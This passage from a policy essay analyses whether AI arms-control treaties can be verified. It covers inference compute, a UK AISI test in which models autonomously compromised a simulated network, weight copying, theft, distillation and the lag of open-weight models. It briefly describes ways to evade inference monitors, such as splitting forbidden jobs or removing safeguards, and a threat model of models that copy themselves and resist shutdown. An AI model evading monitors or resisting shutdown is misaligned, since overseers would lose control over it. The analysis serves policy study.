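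Very long reasoning can also use enough compute to be detectable. If the cost of the larger o3 test rose in proportion to its compute, it was as much as $1.7 million, enough to rent 1,000 chips for about 24 days. Barnett points out that if making a model dangerous in this way takes a lot of compute, perhaps only large clusters that inspectors already monitor could do it.

But the compute needed for a given task is falling here too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports estimates by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, and finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, for models with a fixed budget of 2.5 million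 tokens. Newer models have since exceeded that trend.

A token budget is only a rough guide to hardware, because some models need more computation per token than others. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor on a set of coding tasks and scored slightly higher. The total cost was about the same, because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with even fewer tokens.

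### A simulated break-in for $168

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) shows how little compute one valuable task can take. It describes a test in which AI models tried to compromise a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help. The network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had left weak points in its earlier test networks for models to find, but it left none in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

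Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time and cost, from which it is easy to work out the chip-hours:

| | Time | Cost | Chip-hours at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | $429 | 143 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | $168 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | 5.3 hours | $50 | 17 |

The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no login credentials or internet connection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there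 was less to search but also fewer ways in. The test therefore does not show that the models could get into a live network and stay there unnoticed. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more.

At $3 per chip-hour, $168 pays for one eight-chip server for seven hours. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the price includes any profit OpenAI makes, and OpenAI can spread the cost of its chips over many customers. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the server would be busy for less than three days.

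At 40% utilization, 56 H100-hours come to about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The server would draw around 10 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to pick out. Even the strictest treaty proposal would allow someone to keep eight H100s at home, because it leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored.

Even a large campaign would be hard to detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, provides 240,000 chip-hours a day, enough for more than 4,000 runs of median size. The 100 H100-equivalents that fit in a shipping container would be enough for about 43 a day.

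Limits on cyber weapons may not become much easier to verify even if states come to rely on large AI models for their cyber operations. Those operations would then require chips and data centers, but mostly for training the model. Once the model is trained, an attack needs hardly more equipment than a human hacker does.

### What it would take to monitor inference

Barnett describes two ways to control a dangerous model once it exists. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models.

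Classifying the work is difficult because the treaty's limits would depend on what the work is for. Even a perfect classifier for distinguishing training from inference would not be enough, because a model breaking into a network can use chips in the same way as one checking that network for its owner.

To tell the difference, monitors would have to examine the prompts and answers, which contain users' secrets. Software inside the data center could read them instead and report only suspicious cases. But if it wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, it would raise a million false alarms a day on a service that handles a billion daily requests. An operator could also divide a forbidden job into requests that each look harmless.

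With a list of approved models, inspectors would not have to judge each request, so they would learn much less about customers. They could re-run a random sample of a site's answers, much as they would re-run parts of a declared training run, to check that the answers came from a model on the list. They would also have to make sure that no unlisted model was running on the remaining chips.

Deciding which models to approve is difficult because a model that is harmless with little compute may be dangerous with more. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Regulators would therefore have to test each model with the most compute and the best software that anyone might use, or limit how much compute users can use on a task. They would also have to keep users from removing the model's safeguards.

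Either approach would place heavy demands on small sites. Barnett expects that governments would have to move even small clusters into monitored facilities if those clusters could run a dangerous model. By the report's earlier figures, a server with eight H100s has about 0.00004% of the world's AI computing capacity. An inspector who had accounted for 99.99% of that capacity could still have missed the equivalent of 250 such servers, or 2,000 H100s. That gap hardly matters for a training limit, because 2,000 H100s would need nearly four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model may be prohibitively difficult, and that never training it would be far easier.

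Companies that rent out chips or models can watch some small users. Ansari discusses rules that would make cloud providers verify large customers' identities and intended uses of the chips, and a proposal to have providers set warnings for when a customer's chip-hours approach a legal threshold. Customers could get around such rules by splitting their work among several providers, and someone who needs only 56 chip-hours would be unlikely to trigger a warning.

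A company that serves its own model can do more, because it can examine the requests. After AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards for the riskier kinds of cybersecurity help, according to Thesis9. It reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists, whom it continues to monitor. These measures may stop criminals and foreign agents who have to use OpenAI's service. They would not stop a government that has a comparable model on its own computers, and an arms control agreement has to constrain such governments.

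### Uses that remain visible

The chip estimates below use the same price of $3 per chip-hour, except for the public chatbot.

| Use | Chips occupied | What a verifier could observe |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot serving millions of people | Thousands or more | Buildings, power use and chip purchases |
| 10,000 AI engineers working continuously | About 20,000 | The same, unless the chips are spread over many small sites |
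| 100 AI engineers working continuously | About 200 | Chip records, and the site itself if inspectors know where to look |
| One break-in like AISI's test | About 4 for 15 hours | Almost nothing before the attack |

Activities that require a great deal of AI work at once still need many chips and a lot of data center space. A government could not use a few servers to secretly replace a large part of its civil service with AI agents or analyze the communications of a whole population. Automated AI research is probably also in this group, as long as the agents need large clusters to test their ideas. The same work will take fewer chips each year, but a state competing with others may want to use the freed chips to do more.

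An activity that can do serious harm with a single success has no such footprint. Breaking into one important network is the clearest case, and finding a valuable software flaw or helping to design a pathogen may be others. Here a verifier faces much the same problem as with ordinary cyber operations. Physical inspections have the best chance of preventing these activities during the model's training, or while its weights are still inside a data center that inspectors can watch.

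## Finished models copy and spread like code

Training a model may occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, but the resulting weights are an ordinary file that can leave the data center on a portable drive. Barnett puts the top open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, at around 1 terabyte (TB). Some are larger, including Kimi K3, a 1.56 TB model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

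One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so copying it over a 10-gigabit line takes

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Kimi K3 takes 21. The original stays where it was, and the copy works just as well.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed a missile by watching workers cut it apart. Watching an operator erase a drive doesn't confirm that a state has given up a model, because copies may remain elsewhere. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, even for a state that has honestly erased every copy.

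Ordinary training makes the problem worse because developers spread many copies of the weights across different chips and save numerous checkpoints, or snapshots of the model partway through training. Tamper-proof logs could record these copies, but someone might still extract the weights from the hardware. An employee of the developer is most likely to succeed, since the machines are in the developer's own building. Barnett would therefore start monitoring a developer as soon as it creates a dangerous model, but admits that someone may have taken a copy before the monitors arrive.

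A limit on holding models thus meets the same obstacle as a limit on holding exploits. Models are harder to limit in one respect. An exploit stops working on any computer whose owner has patched the flaw, but nobody can fix or recall a model on someone else's computer.

The size of the file helps defenders a little. If a data center's outgoing connection were limited to 10 megabits per second, sending 1 TB would take more than nine days, and guards might notice. But a site that serves millions of users needs a faster connection.

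### Open release

Most capable models spread because their developers choose to release them. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to AI models. Moonshot's license requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement first, but a license has little force against a foreign government.

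According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. AISI calls the resulting risk irreversible.

The spread of finished models already matters for cyber weapons. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A state that holds such a model can make exploits when it needs them, so a treaty that counted only finished exploits would miss much of that state's capability.

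Recipients can also train a released model further. The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, according to the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s reach that amount in about six months. The proposal leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so a violator willing to wait could break this rule without owning enough chips to be monitored.

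### Theft

There is little public evidence of model theft, partly because a thief who wants to use a model has no reason to announce the theft. The best-known case is a leak from March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Meta could not get the weights back.

Paul Scharre pointed out that year in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that it takes only one person to leak a model. In the same article, White House adviser Anne Neuberger said the government had briefed leading AI companies on protecting their models. Barnett sees slightly more hope if only a small group has the weights, because the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further. But it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody in the group had made another copy.

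If a state suddenly used a model far better than its known chips could have trained, a verifier would have only weak evidence of theft. The state could instead have found better algorithms or learned from a rival's model without stealing it.

### Distillation

A model's abilities can also be copied through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Guarding the strong model's weights doesn't prevent this, because distillation doesn't require access to them.

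In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to train six smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 73% on a mathematics contest where R1 scored 80%. Outsiders can also train on a model's outputs this way, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

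Distillation takes very little compute. Training uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 32 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers takes

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 10^10 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s could do this in three and a half days. Even the strictest treaty proposal requires monitoring only above 10^22 FLOP, about five times the compute used here. The student has to start from a reasonably good model, but developers have already released many of these. A high score on one contest also doesn't mean that the student has learned all of its teacher's abilities.

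### How far open-weight models lag behind

These routes make it useful to know how soon a capability in a closed model becomes available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a general capability index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the score of the best open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

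The lag between open-weight and closed models looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index that covers only cyber skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171.

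Other estimates come from AISI, from Epoch AI for capability in general, from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and from a comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*

| Source | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months |
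| AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index, in October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from when the lag was measured, because it grows by a day every day between releases. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on July 27. If no better open-weight model appeared in the meantime, the lag would have reached 194 days by November 3. It dropped to 64 days on November 4, when the weights of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out. Barry's estimate dates from October, before that release, so a new measurement might be lower.

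Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depend on the test. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, which left open-weight models further behind in that field. Open-weight models also do relatively worse on long tasks and on private questions that developers cannot prepare for. Both are closer to what an attacker needs than a public quiz is, so I expect the longer estimates of the lag to be the better guide to dangerous uses.

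These comparisons all use closed models that the public can buy. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind the best existing models longer.

If the cyber lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September, by about spring 2027. Anyone with enough chips could then attempt the kind of break-in that AISI simulated, with no company watching the requests. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the latest jumps. A treaty could also slow open-weight developers, because they need large clusters for pretraining, as closed developers do.

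### Barnett's case for acting before training

Barnett observes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Monitoring large clusters is no longer enough once a dangerous model exists, so Barnett concludes that restraint has to come before one is built.

Barnett examines 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classes five as almost impossible to reverse:

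- continued algorithmic progress
- new ways of building AI, and gains from running models for longer
- development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- release of such a model
- release of models that can survive without human help

The last item refers to models that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and resist shutdown. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail.

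All five leave behind a method or a file that people can copy. Barnett rates hardware problems as less permanent. If governments lost track of chips, recovering them would be difficult but not almost impossible, because the chips would still exist somewhere. Distributed training is also a method that people can copy, but Barnett rates it only as difficult to reverse, perhaps because governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters.

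These ratings are judgments, and Barnett acknowledges that the argument has a practical weakness, because nobody can tell exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. Barnett proposes acting early. But a cautious limit would also stop many harmless and useful models, and governments would have to accept this loss before seeing the danger.

The definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is also broad. It includes models that someone could modify to cause a catastrophe, or that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor. Barnett's plan lets people keep running existing models on the assumption that none of them meets this definition. If a model whose weights are already public does meet it, a ban on further training would come too late to stop that model from spreading, though it could still prevent worse ones.

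### The chips a copy needs

Running a large model takes much more hardware than running an exploit. To answer at a useful speed, the chips have to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. A 1 TB model therefore needs at least

1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12.5,

or 13 chips with 80 GB each, such as H100s. Servers usually contain eight, so in practice the owner needs two servers. The spare memory holds the text that the model is working on.

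Kimi K3 needs more hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which only 104 billion are active for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different parameters. Dividing the size of the weights by the memory of one chip suggests that 20 H100s could hold them, but Spheron, a company that rents out chips, recommends 32. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips is also enough, and Spheron was renting one for about $54 an hour in November. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists set-ups of 32 H200s or 16 GB200s for one copy.

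The comparison with code holds for copying and hiding a model, but only partly for using it. A thief with a laptop can run an exploit but not Kimi K3. Chip controls can keep many criminals and small groups from running such a model, at least if cloud companies check who rents their servers. They do much less against a government that has hundreds of thousands of chips and can easily spare the 32 needed to run it.

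Running a model for many users still takes many chips. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

### How long a 16-chip floor would last

Scher and colleagues propose a floor of 16 H100-equivalents, which measures computing capacity, but running a model depends mainly on memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total. MIRI explains that the thresholds are meant to prevent the training of superintelligence while sparing most household and personal use. Sixteen H100s are far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but they may have enough memory to run one.

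| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can run it | Fits on 16 H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion parameters | Up to 640 GB | 8 chips with 80 GB each | Yes |
| A model of 1 TB | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s | Yes, just |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1,561 GB | 32 H100s or 8 B300s | No |

vLLM's guide *Kimi K2.6* gives the figure for the smallest model. An owner could run that model without any monitoring on half the permitted chips. Kimi K3 needs only about a fifth more memory than 16 H100s have. If the rules limited only computing capacity, an owner could make up the difference with chips such as H200s, which have more memory at the same speed. An owner could also keep part of Kimi K3 in a computer's ordinary memory and accept much slower answers.

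The margin is unlikely to last, because models of a given size keep improving. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. By Raschka's dates, Kimi K3 matched the best closed models of late April, and K3.1 Pro matched those of early September. In the 100 days between the two releases, Moonshot gained more than four months of frontier progress without making the model larger.

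How soon a capability that now takes 1,561 GB will fit on 16 H100s depends on how quickly the memory it needs shrinks. If that memory halves every T months, it falls to M gigabytes after

months = T × log₂(1,561 ÷ M)

| Memory available | Halving every 12 months | Halving every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 GB, 16 H100s | 3 months | 2 months |
| 640 GB, one server with eight H100s | 15 months | 8 months |
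| 80 GB, a single H100 | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |

Both rates are illustrative. DeepSeek's small models suggest that the model size needed for skills such as mathematics can fall quickly, while broad knowledge may require larger models. Moonshot has already made one of the easiest memory savings by storing most weights in 4 bits instead of 16. But even at the slower rate, a model as capable as today's best open-weight model would fit on 16 H100s within a few months.

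The newest models may still need more chips than that, since developers keep making them larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is nearly three times the size of Kimi K2. The floor could therefore keep restricting the most advanced models without restricting any fixed ability, such as finding exploits in a browser.

Governments could lower the floor, but it would soon cover ordinary computers. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A floor of one H100 would cover a group of ten gaming PCs, and inspectors would have to look for such groups in homes and small offices.
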